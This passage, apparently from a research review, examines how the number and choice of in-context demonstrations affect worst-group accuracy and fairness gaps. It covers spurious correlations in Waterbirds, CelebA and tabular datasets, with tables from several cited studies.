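The conventional methods got worse between 4 and 16 demonstrations and then improved sharply, which rounding would explain. A context of 16 has eight birds of each class, and 10% of eight is less than one, so these contexts may have contained no minority examples. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention this effect only for another dataset, where classes with fewer than ten examples had none from the minority group, but the Waterbirds-severe figures fit it well.

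If that is right, the left side of the table shows what happens in fully confounded contexts. As the context grew from 4 to 16 examples, nearest neighbour's accuracy fell from 5.4% to 3.5% with the obvious background but rose from 65.3% to 79.2% with the original one. The birds and labels were the same, so the difference must come from how easily the method could detect each feature.

The transformer with both changes reached 61.9% worst-group accuracy with only four demonstrations. If these were confounded, its preference for the bird must have come from training. That would be an example of the prior-knowledge view in a network whose training history is known.

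### How well the learner can read each feature

A simple calculation shows why readability matters. Suppose a learner always reads the background correctly and reads the bird correctly with probability *a*, which is the same on both backgrounds. Suppose also that the background matches the label with probability *r*.

The learner has to make a choice only when its reading of the bird and the background point to different labels. This happens in two ways. Either the example is from a majority group and the learner misread the bird, which has probability *r* × (1 − *a*), or the example is from a minority group and the learner read the bird correctly, which has probability (1 − *r*) × *a*. For data like the demonstrations, the background is the better guide whenever

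*r* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *r*) × *a*

which simplifies to *r* > *a*. The best rule follows whichever feature is more often right.

Here is the calculation for 1,000 demonstrations with *r* = 0.9, so 900 are from majority groups and 100 from minority groups:

| | *a* = 0.85 | *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts where the background is right | 135 | 45 |
| Conflicts where the reading of the bird is right | 85 | 95 |
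| Best rule | follow the background | follow the bird |
| Average accuracy on data like the demonstrations | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on minority groups | 0% | 95% |

A 10-point improvement in identifying the bird raises average accuracy by 5 points and minority accuracy by 95. At *a* = 0.85, the learner could get 85% in every group by following the bird. But it maximizes average accuracy, so it uses the shortcut instead, which raises the average by 5 points and lowers minority accuracy to zero.

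This suggests another way a longer context could help. A learner that starts with 768 unlabelled numbers needs examples to learn which ones describe the bird, so *a* rises with the number of demonstrations. Once *a* passes *r*, the best rule is to use the bird instead of the background, even though the share of counterexamples is still 10%. The counterexample arithmetic in the section on recovery left out this effect because it assumed that the model could already recognise the bird.

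The probe figures fit this account. If the learner can read the background correctly only 65% of the time, that reading matches the label in 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 62%, of cases, far below the 95% for the bird. For embeddings from ResNet-50, an older image network, the probes read the background correctly about 81% of the time and the bird about 85%. The background reading would then match the label in 75% of cases, which makes the shortcut more accurate than before but still less accurate than using the bird.

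On Waterbirds-severe, the background predicts the label 90% of the time, close to the 95% for the bird with 512 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, a learner probably recognizes the bird less accurately, so the background can easily be the better predictor. If the minority share were 5%, as in the original training set, the bird and the background would predict the label about equally well even with 512 demonstrations.

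Real learners don't switch this abruptly. They can recognize a pelican from the bird itself and use the background only for a distant brown bird that is harder to identify. That may be why ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-severe was 76% at 512 demonstrations, between the two extremes in the calculation.

The same formula explains the effect of balanced queries. When all groups are equally common among the queries, *r* is 0.5 for the images that count in training, so any learner that identifies the bird better than chance does best by following the bird.

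### Blond hair and a dip in the curve

Harutyunyan and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The label was whether the person was blond, and the spurious feature was the person's sex. In each context, 45% of the demonstrations were blond women, 5% were blond men, and non-blond men and women made up 25% each. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were much lower than for birds:

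| Demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 24.9 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| Shuffling only | 20.7 | 17.3 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 26.0 |
| Shuffling and balanced queries | 26.9 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 37.3 | 47.3 | 54.7 | 60.5 | 68.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.9 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 37.8 |
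| ERM | 30.7 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| GroupDRO | 35.3 | 34.6 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 47.1 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 61.5 |

With the ordinary recipe, the curve was flat again. With shuffling alone, accuracy fell to 12.4% at 16 demonstrations and didn't rise above its starting point until 512. ERM and GroupDRO also had their lowest scores at 16. Whether more examples would seem to entrench the shortcut or remove it therefore depends on whether a study stops at 16 demonstrations or starts there.

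Rounding may explain the turning point here too, since 5% of 16 demonstrations is less than one blond man. But the shuffled transformer's worst-group accuracy was still only 16.2% at 128 demonstrations, with about six blond men in the context as counterexamples.

The readability calculation may explain why blond men are so hard to classify. Among 1,000 such demonstrations, 250 are non-blond men and 50 are blond men. If a learner reads hair colour correctly 80% of the time, 90 men look blond to it, but only 40 of them are. Its best guess for every man is therefore "not blond", which is wrong for all the blond men. It should call a man who looks blond "blond" only if it reads hair colour correctly more than 83% of the time, whereas the threshold for women is only 64%. This explanation remains untested because the paper gives no probe accuracy for hair colour.

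The worst-group accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification stayed between 36% and 38% as the number of demonstrations rose from 4 to 512. If a language model classified faces by similarity, as Gemini seemed to do with lists of numbers, its worst-group accuracy might not recover with any number of demonstrations.

Balanced queries improved worst-group accuracy on this dataset, but only when combined with shuffling. Without shuffling, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% regardless of the number of demonstrations. With both changes, it reached 68.5% at 512 demonstrations and was still rising, compared with 61.5% for GroupDRO. Also labelling each demonstration with the person's sex helped most in shorter contexts, raising accuracy at 16 demonstrations from 27.0% to 39.2%.

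A larger transformer with 120 million parameters had the same dip with shuffling alone. With both changes, it reached 55.5% at 512 demonstrations, lower than the smaller transformer, but its five runs varied widely. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that settings tuned for the smaller transformer did not suit the larger one, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of size.

In one text task, the network had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The spurious feature was the presence of words such as "never" and "nothing", which are unusually common in contradictions. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.4% with 2 demonstrations to 86.8% with 16, then gained less than a point by 512. The transformer with both changes was at 87.8% with 16 and stayed there. On this task, little reliance on the shortcut remained for a longer context to strengthen or remove.

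### What the trained learner could not do elsewhere

The improvement on Waterbirds might mean the transformer had learned to detect and discard spurious features in general. To test this, Harutyunyan and colleagues gave other tasks to the transformer trained with both changes on ordinary Waterbirds.

When there was no shortcut, the model told pairs of bird species apart with 99.7% accuracy after 100 demonstrations, and pairs of amphibian or mammal categories with 98.5% accuracy after 512. Swapping the two Waterbirds labels lowered its worst-group accuracy by only about 5 points, so it was learning what the labels meant from the demonstrations.

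On Waterbirds-severe, however, it scored 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. Its predictions followed the background every time, even though the birds were familiar and the contexts still contained counterexamples.

The researchers suspected that this transformer had learned to ignore one particular spurious feature, the Waterbirds background. They tested this by making the background the label. In group-balanced contexts, where the bird carries no information about the label, the transformer's accuracy was 58.5% overall and 41.3% on the worst group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe trained to read the background from the same embeddings reached only about 65%. In their other test, which is more convincing, information about the background became harder to recover from one layer of the transformer to the next. This did not happen with the ordinary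 recipe.

The model may have learned that the background is the weaker of two patterns in the data. That would work on ordinary Waterbirds and fail completely when the background is the stronger pattern. The model can't simply have memorised which numbers in the embeddings describe the background, since randomly rotating the embeddings didn't change its accuracy.

### Training on many different shortcuts

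Training a network on many different shortcuts might teach it to handle a new one. Harutyunyan and colleagues created such shortcuts using iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. For each sequence, they picked two categories at random, such as two species. In 10% of each category's examples, they replaced between 0 and 199 of the 768 numbers representing the image with numbers copied from the other category. The copied positions changed from sequence to sequence. They trained the network on four million sequences from 191 categories and kept 48 other categories for testing.

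In the best version, each demonstration's label also included its group. A quarter of the queries repeated an earlier demonstration, which encouraged the model to use information from earlier in the context.

This network reached 99.1% accuracy on minority examples of the unseen categories with 400 demonstrations. But the shortcuts were mild, since GroupDRO scored 99.0% and even a network trained in the ordinary way scored 94.5%.

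Ordinary Waterbirds was a better test, because the network had never trained on it and its backgrounds did not come from copied numbers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% with 4 examples to 92.2% with 256. That matched the transformer trained on Waterbirds itself and beat GroupDRO's 89.8%. A network can therefore learn to handle shortcuts in a way that carries over to a new dataset.

It did not carry over to Waterbirds-severe, where the network's worst-group accuracy never rose above 2.4%, even though each demonstration included a group label that identified its background. GroupDRO used the same labels and reached 78.6% with 256 demonstrations. When the researchers gradually strengthened the added background, the network performed adequately until the addition was about 40% as large as an average embedding.

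Shuffling made this failure worse, although it had helped a lot before, and Harutyunyan and colleagues could not explain why. Networks trained on iNaturalist without shuffling kept a worst-group accuracy of roughly 50% to 60% on Waterbirds-severe.

Off-the-shelf models train on far more varied data than this, and some of it presumably contains misleading correlations. But in ordinary text, what follows a list of examples usually resembles the list, which is closer to the ordinary recipe than to balanced queries. General training may therefore not teach a model to avoid relying on a correlation that holds throughout its prompt.

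### Off-the-shelf models with hundreds of demonstrations

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report worst-group accuracy for an off-the-shelf language or vision-language model with hundreds of skewed demonstrations. Vlontzos and colleagues tested the tabular model TabPFN with up to 512 rows, but measured its sensitivity to a spurious signal, not its accuracy by group.

Most studies of language models that do measure accuracy separately for each group use far fewer examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave Llama 3 8B and GPT-Neo between 2 and 32 demonstrations. All demonstrations with one label were long, and all with the other were short. They sorted the test texts into six bins by length and measured each label's accuracy in each bin.

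The models generally began to use length at around eight demonstrations, and the effect typically grew with more demonstrations, even though the difference in length shrank. It shrank because the researchers always used the longest and shortest texts available, so larger prompts had to include less extreme ones. With Tang and colleagues' trigger sentence, by contrast, the drop in accuracy generally became smaller between two and eight demonstrations. Neither experiment included examples where the shortcut fails, so neither could show whether such examples help models recover.

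Wang and colleagues used at most 32 demonstrations and balanced them. Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring how worst-group accuracy changes as demonstrations are added. They tracked GPT-4o's accuracy for patients with light and dark skin as the prompt grew, but they drew the demonstrations from only 311 images and did not make skin type correlate with the diagnosis.

The evidence for larger numbers of demonstrations is about overall performance rather than worst-group accuracy. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024), the largest such test on images, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 demonstrations. Its 14 datasets included skin lesions, satellite images, pets and wildlife camera photographs. On the ten classification datasets, both models scored about 17 points higher on average with the best number of demonstrations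 for each dataset than with none. Because the best number was chosen afterwards, the gain is somewhat larger than a user could expect.

Gemini's accuracy usually rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in demonstrations. On satellite images of land use, for example, it rose about 21 points each time. But GPT-4o's accuracy often dropped sharply at first and then rose well above where it had started. These contexts had no planted shortcut, so a V-shaped curve of worst-group accuracy isn't enough to show that a model adopted a shortcut and later dropped it.

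Gains like these can also hide a loss in a minority group. On one dataset, which asks whether a tissue image contains a tumour, Gemini's accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. If a tenth of the test images came from a minority group, the average would still be 83% if accuracy fell from 71% to 20% on that group and rose from 71% to 90% on the rest. Nothing suggests this happened, but we can't rule it out from the overall figure. Dividing the existing results into groups would not help much, because the test set had only 100 images. With four groups of 25, each group's score would have a standard error of about 7 or 8 points.

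Jiang and colleagues found no benefit from demonstrations in two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5. More recent tests also found that long prompts help some models and harm others:

- *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models up to 512 examples of arithmetic with altered rules. GPT-5 improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off. Llama 3 8B improved moderately but dropped sharply after 128, and two very small models never learned the rules.
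- *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance rose, peaked and then declined in every model tested. Beyond 900 examples it fell sharply, even in the larger ones.
- Rostami found that one small vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from guessing as correctly labelled demonstrations accumulated.

Rostami's result shows that a model can score below chance without any planted shortcut. A below-chance score usually suggests that a model is following a wrong rule, but in a test with skewed demonstrations it does not by itself show that the rule is the shortcut.

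Existing benchmarks for long prompts don't show how worst-group accuracy changes with the number of examples either. *MMLongBench* (2025) fits about 500 images, some of them of birds, into a prompt of 128,000 tokens and replaces the class names with random numbers, so models have to learn from the demonstrations. But it scores models by class, not by group, and its longer prompts add classes, from 5 in the shortest to 50 in the longest, while keeping about ten examples per class. A drop in accuracy on longer prompts could therefore mean that the task got harder, and flat accuracy would not show that more examples of the same class don't help.

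The amount of computation required probably helps explain why nobody has made the missing measurement. Harutyunyan and colleagues used 8,192 queries, each with its own context, for every context size. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 256 tokens per image for Qwen3-VL, so 512 images would take up about 131,000 tokens. Repeating the experiment with an off-the-shelf model would mean processing more than a billion tokens for the longest context size alone.

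Some designs need less compute but make it harder to test accuracy by group. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that people who use very long prompts often choose one random set of demonstrations and reuse it for every query, so that they can cache the model's processing of it. All the results then depend on one draw. A random set of 500 Waterbirds training images contains about six waterbirds on land on average, but one set could easily contain three and another nine.

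Jiang and colleagues saved money by putting up to 50 queries in one prompt, which often didn't hurt accuracy and sometimes raised it. When the prompt had no demonstrations, part of the gain came from the model seeing the other queries, which gave it a better idea of the kind of images and classes involved. In a test of shortcuts, a batch with equal numbers from every group would show the model many birds on the "wrong" background. The model wouldn't get this hint if it saw the queries one at a time, so batching could make it look more robust than it is.

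## Whether the choice of examples matters more than their number

Someone with 5,000 labelled examples and room for 20 in the prompt has to choose which 20 to show the model. Researchers test how much that choice matters by keeping the number of examples fixed and changing the rule for choosing them.

### Choosing examples for accuracy

Most selection rules aim to raise average accuracy. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Amplifier*, tested what four of them do to the gap between women and men. The models had to name the emotion in a sentence (anger, fear, joy or sadness) about someone whose name or pronoun indicated their gender. Each prompt had 18 demonstrations from a pool of 400, chosen by one of these rules:

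- Random: draw them by chance.
- Perplexity: rank examples by how well the model predicts their text.
- Similarity: take the examples closest in meaning to the query.
- DPP (determinantal point process): take a set that is relevant to the query but also varied.

The table averages their results over four models from 2021 and 2022 with up to 13 billion parameters. The last column is the average accuracy minus half the gap. If the test has equal numbers of women and men, this is the accuracy for the gender with the lower accuracy.

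| Selection rule | Accuracy | Gap between genders | Accuracy for worse-served gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.0% | 4.0 points | 79.0% |
| Perplexity | 83.3% | 6.5 points | 80.0% |
| Similarity | 87.0% | 3.3 points | 85.4% |
| DPP | 89.5% | 3.3 points | 87.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that choosing examples for accuracy does not ensure low bias. For example, the perplexity rule was more accurate than random selection but had a larger gap between genders. But the most accurate rule also did best for the worse-served gender, beating random selection by about 9 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the models improving on both genders.

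They also tested DPP on detecting toxic comments, where it raised average accuracy over five models from 76.2% to 82.8% but nearly doubled one measure of the gender gap, from 7.4 to 14.4 points. Another measure of the gap in the same table fell from 5.8 to 4.0 points. If the task had only two labels, as toxicity detection usually does, the two measures should be equal under the paper's definitions, so this result is hard to interpret.

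Their claim that demonstrations can amplify bias is about the worst random draw. They repeated each test with different draws, and for some models the largest gap with demonstrations exceeded the largest gap without them. In one striking case, OPT-6.7B recognized 88% of sad sentences about women and 42% of those about men with demonstrations, compared with 52% and 68% without them.

Those percentages are consistent with very small groups, such as 22 of 25 sentences and 10 of 24. With 25 sentences for each emotion and gender, a model that was right 81% of the time for everyone would still show a gender gap in at least one emotion. The largest of the four gaps would average about 16 points by chance alone, and Guo and colleagues measured about that much with random selection. For DPP, the gap expected by chance and the measured gap are both about 13 points. Only the perplexity rule gave a gap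 well above chance (21 points against 15). An unlucky choice of demonstrations is still a concern for a user who deploys a single prompt, but these results are weak evidence that demonstrations made the models treat women and men differently.

### A learned prefix instead of different examples

ReBE, the remedy Guo and colleagues propose, puts a short series of trainable vectors in front of the prompt and leaves the demonstrations and the model's weights unchanged. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The first penalises incorrect labels. The second, a contrastive loss, pulls together the model's internal representations of sentences with the same emotion but different genders, and pushes apart those with the same gender but different emotions.

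They compared ReBE with two ways of changing the context: equal numbers of women and men, and a "counterfactual" context, which presumably adds copies of the examples with the gender changed. These are the results for OPT-6.7B, where the gap is the largest difference between genders in the share of any one emotion that the model recognized:

| Context | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap in the worst draw |
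|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 18 points | 47 points |
| Gender-balanced | 80% | 17 points | 33 points |
| Counterfactual | 77% | 15 points | 37 points |
| DPP | 87% | 14 points | 27 points |
| Random with ReBE | 78% | 15 points | 32 points |
| DPP with ReBE | 87% | 12 points | 25 points |

Gender balancing helped in the worst draw but hardly changed the average. Most of the improvement in the last row came from DPP, which doesn't use gender. ReBE also requires gender labels for its training examples and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models rarely have.

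A small gap alone does not show that a method works. When Guo and colleagues trained the prefix of another model, GPT-J, with only the contrastive loss, the average gap fell to 2 points, but accuracy also fell to 26%, about chance for four emotions.

### Choosing examples by demographic group

*Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2024) compared five rules for selecting ten demonstrations, using 12 language models from 2023 or earlier. The rules were random selection, similarity selection, a diverse set (one example from each of ten clusters), examples only from the query's own demographic group, and a representative set (such as five women and five men). The tasks were detecting offensive posts, identifying occupations from biographies and judging the sentiment of tweets.

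Their averages over all 12 models are hard to interpret because several models could barely do the tasks. With a diverse set of examples, for example, UL2 had no gap between women and men on the biographies, but its F1 score was 0.9 out of 100. The table therefore covers only the four models they name as the best performers: davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Flan-UL2 and the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The gap is the largest difference in recall (the share of true cases the model finds) between demographic groups, in percentage points.

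| Demonstrations | Offensive posts: F1 | Offensive posts: gap | Biographies: F1 | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 16.3 | 79.8 | 10.6 |
| Random | 66.9 | 22.7 | 83.4 | 13.9 |
| Similar to the query | 66.9 | 24.4 | 85.2 | 11.6 |
| Diverse | 65.4 | 29.2 | 81.8 | 13.7 |
| Same group as the query | 65.2 | 14.9 | 83.4 | 11.7 |
| Representative | 66.9 | 19.5 | 83.4 | 12.6 |

On offensive posts, changing the rule for selecting examples shifted F1 by less than 2 points but nearly doubled the gap between racial groups. On the biographies, the gap between groups varied by about 2 points, and on tweets it stayed between 1.4 and 4.5 points under every rule.

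Aguirre and colleagues recommend similarity selection as the best compromise between performance and fairness, but among these four models it had the second-largest gap on offensive posts. They found that choosing examples from the query's own group was the least successful rule across all 12 models, yet here it had the smallest gap on that task. Much of the variation comes from Llama 2, whose gap ranged from 7 to 51 points depending on the rule. The gap, which is the largest difference among several racial groups, is also a noisy measure. The study suggests that the choice of examples can matter a lot for group results, but that none of the rules tested was reliably good.

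### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Correctly labelled examples made some models perform much worse in an experiment by Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations of sentiment classification. The researchers replaced some of them with edited versions whose meaning had changed, and updated the labels to match. For example, they edited a sentence that began "I can say" and called a film wonderful so that it began "I can't say", and changed its label from positive to negative.

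Replacing all 32 demonstrations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences from 98.2% to 66.0%, and Llama-2-7B's from 96.4% to 56.9%. Accuracy barely changed for the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, which are from newer families. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts, such as a sentence about the sunrise, lowered accuracy much less, so the loss of useful examples can't explain the drop.

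A shortcut could explain it. If every demonstration negates its key word, "wonderful" appears in negative examples and "dull" in positive ones. A model can fit all 32 labels either by reversing the key word's sentiment or by interpreting the whole sentence. The context is fully confounded even though every label is correct, and queries without a negation are the minority group. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the models treated the reversal as part of the rule.

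The order of the examples mattered too. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations replaced, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the replacements were in random positions and 58.1% when they were in the 28 positions closest to the query.

The newer large models' accuracy also changed little on logic puzzles when Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight worked examples. On the hardest puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 87.1% to 86.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%. The choice of examples may therefore matter less for stronger models, at least when the prompt makes the task clear. Every sentiment prompt included an instruction to do sentiment analysis, and instructions had already helped the instruction-tuned GPT-3 choose between two rules.

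### Choosing rows for tabular models

A tabular model's context can contain thousands of rows, which gives selection rules more to work with. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, compared several ways of preparing the context on eight datasets, including income, health insurance and credit risk. The groups were defined by sex, race or age. These are averages over the eight datasets for TabPFN, with the gaps in percentage points:

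| Context | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 76.9% | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 76.9% | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Correlation with the group removed | 77.0% | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Rows of uncertain group (logistic regression) | 76.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Rows of uncertain group (TabPFN) | 76.0% | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Taking equal numbers of examples from each group made almost no difference. Removing the correlation widened the recall gap, from 5.5 to 27.4 points on the income data. This method shifts the values in all the other columns until none of them correlates with sex, but the shift itself can reveal a person's sex. Suppose it adds 0.3 years to every man's age and subtracts 0.3 from every woman's. A 40-year-old man then appears as 40.3 and a 40-year-old woman as 39.7, so the decimals reveal their sex. On the income data, TabPFN could identify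 a person's sex with 100% accuracy after the change, up from 77%.

When Kenfack and colleagues changed only the rows in the context, that accuracy fell to 54% and the gaps on the income data shrank. S-swap, which swaps spurious values between environments, also changes only the context.

The most successful rule keeps rows whose group is hard to guess. The researchers trained a classifier on a fifth of the data to predict each person's group from the other columns. They used part of that data to find a margin that covers 95% of the classifier's errors, and kept a row only if both groups fell within the margin. With a margin of 0.8, for example, they would keep the row of someone the classifier rated 60% likely to be a woman but drop the row of someone it rated 95% likely. This left less information in TabPFN's context about how group and outcome were connected.

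The rule worked well on some datasets and badly on others. When the task was to predict whether annotators rated a face as attractive, the TabPFN version of the rule cut the recall gap between women and men from 12.0 to 3.5 points. On the health insurance dataset, it raised the gap from 5.1 to 7.8 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the shorter context left after dropping rows.

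Liu and colleagues removed 70% of a subgroup from the context, such as women who work long hours in the census data, but kept the context at 500 rows. This had no consistent effect on the gap in error rates between groups. Compared with an undistorted context of the same size, TabPFN's accuracy on the census data fell from 86% to 81%, and the gap rose from 29 to 34 points. On the bank and law student data, accuracy barely changed and the gap shrank (from 49 to 18 points on the bank data).

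### What balancing requires

Most of these tests balanced the number of people from each group but not the labels within each group, so they don't show that balancing the examples is useless. Suppose a prompt about income has eight men and eight women, and six of the men but only two of the women have high incomes. A model that guesses income from sex alone would be right on 12 of the 16. To break the link, the prompt would need four people from each combination of sex and income. Kenfack and colleagues and Aguirre and colleagues used equal numbers from each demographic group, which leaves any such link in place.

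Removing the correlation from the examples does not always close the gap either. In the medical experiments, GPT-4o's gap between patients with light and dark skin grew as the prompt got longer, even though both groups had the same cancer rate in the prompt.

Full balancing also requires a group label for every candidate example. The uncertainty rule requires group labels only for the fifth of the data used to train the classifier.

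People can balance a prompt only across the features they have thought of. A prompt with equal numbers of each bird on each background might still have most of its waterbirds photographed at dusk. Balancing also takes more examples as the number of spurious features grows. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two classes and one binary spurious feature. With five such features it would have 64 groups, so a prompt would need at least 64 examples to include one from each.

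The rarest group also limits the size of a balanced prompt. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land, so a balanced prompt without repeats can have at most 224 examples, less than 5% of the training set. This limit hardly matters for a prompt of 16 examples, but it rules out a balanced prompt of 512.

Balancing may also lower average accuracy if the spurious feature remains useful after deployment. In the earlier calculation with a learner that identified birds correctly 85% of the time, ignoring the background lowered accuracy by 5 points on data like the demonstrations. Equal representation lowered accuracy by 1 point for OPT-6.7B and not at all on average for TabPFN, but it removes less of the useful information. On Adult, a census dataset outside the main eight, the uncertainty rule cut TabPFN's recall gap from 8.8 to 3.9 points but also lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to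 82.1%.

Demonstrations chosen to counter a bias can also overcorrect. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 examples in which text length predicted the label, then tried to undo the bias with 16 demonstrations. They tested only length bias. Randomly chosen demonstrations largely removed it in Llama 3 8B. Demonstrations that reversed the pattern, such as long texts with the label previously paired with short ones, gave the model the opposite bias. Schoch and Ji note that random selection works here only if the pool itself has no strong link between length and label.

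### Unlabelled examples from the place of use

Another option is to choose examples, even unlabelled ones, from the setting where the model will be used. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) trained image models to use such examples. All the images in a training sequence came from one environment, such as one person's handwriting. The model predicted each image's label from that image and the ones before it, without seeing the earlier labels. At test time, it received images from a new writer in the same way. Seeing more of a person's handwriting makes it easier to tell whether a curved stroke is a 2 or a Z.

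The table compares their method with ordinary ERM training, which ignores the context. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy on any single test environment, such as one writer or one angle of rotation.

| Test | ERM | No examples | 25 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, average | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Handwriting, worst | 59.0% | 59.8% | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| Rotated digits, average | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
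| Rotated digits, worst | 80.8% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Distorted photographs, average | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Distorted photographs, worst | 9.5% | 18.8% | 19.2% | 19.4% |

On handwriting, 25 unlabelled examples raised accuracy for the worst writer by almost 10 points, and another 75 added just over 1 point. On the distorted photographs, most of the gain over ERM appeared without any examples, so it came from the training. On tumour images from a new hospital, the method scored 92.0% without examples and 90.8% with 100, compared with 68.6% for ERM, so the training produced that gain too. The same transformer trained without contexts did no better than ERM on most of these tests, so the architecture alone does not explain the gains.

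None of these tests had a spurious feature whose link with the label changed. Gupta and colleagues leave such cases to future work and warn that a model might adapt to a harmful correlation in its new environment. The Waterbirds dataset shows how unlabelled examples could mislead a model. About 26% of its training images have a water background, compared with 50% of its test images. A model could detect this increase from unlabelled test images, but it could not learn from them that the background no longer predicts the bird. If it still relied on the background, it would predict that half the birds were waterbirds, when the true share is 22%.

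### Changing the number and the choice together

A study has to vary both the choice and the number of examples to show which matters more. Guo and colleagues varied the number only when using ReBE. As the number increased, accuracy rose, while the gaps tended to fall and then rise. Aguirre and colleagues tried both five and ten examples but dropped the five-example prompts because they saw no meaningful difference. Qiu and colleagues used a fixed number of examples for each task.

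Schoch and Ji varied both the choice and the number of demonstrations, testing skewed and random selections at each prompt size. When Llama 3 judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, its accuracy differed more between short and long texts with skewed selections than with random ones. The bias from a skewed selection typically grew with the number of demonstrations, at least with a skew this extreme.

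Kenfack and colleagues varied the context from 100 to 5,000 rows. TabPFN's accuracy rose substantially with more rows, especially at first. The gaps between groups rose slightly until about 700 rows and then levelled off. At every size, removing the correlation gave the largest gaps, and choosing rows whose group was uncertain gave the smallest. The choice of rows affected the gaps more than the number of rows did, but the number had more effect on average accuracy.

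Worst-group accuracy depends on both average accuracy and the gap between groups. With two groups of equal size, raising average accuracy by 4 points without changing the gap raises the worse group's accuracy by 4 points, while narrowing the gap by 4 points at the same average raises it by only 2. A longer context that raises average accuracy but leaves the gap unchanged can therefore help the worse group more than narrowing the gap would.

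This seems to have happened with the small transformers that Harutyunyan and colleagues trained on ordinary Waterbirds, where the background was hard to read. Lengthening the skewed context raised worst-group accuracy far more than balancing it did.
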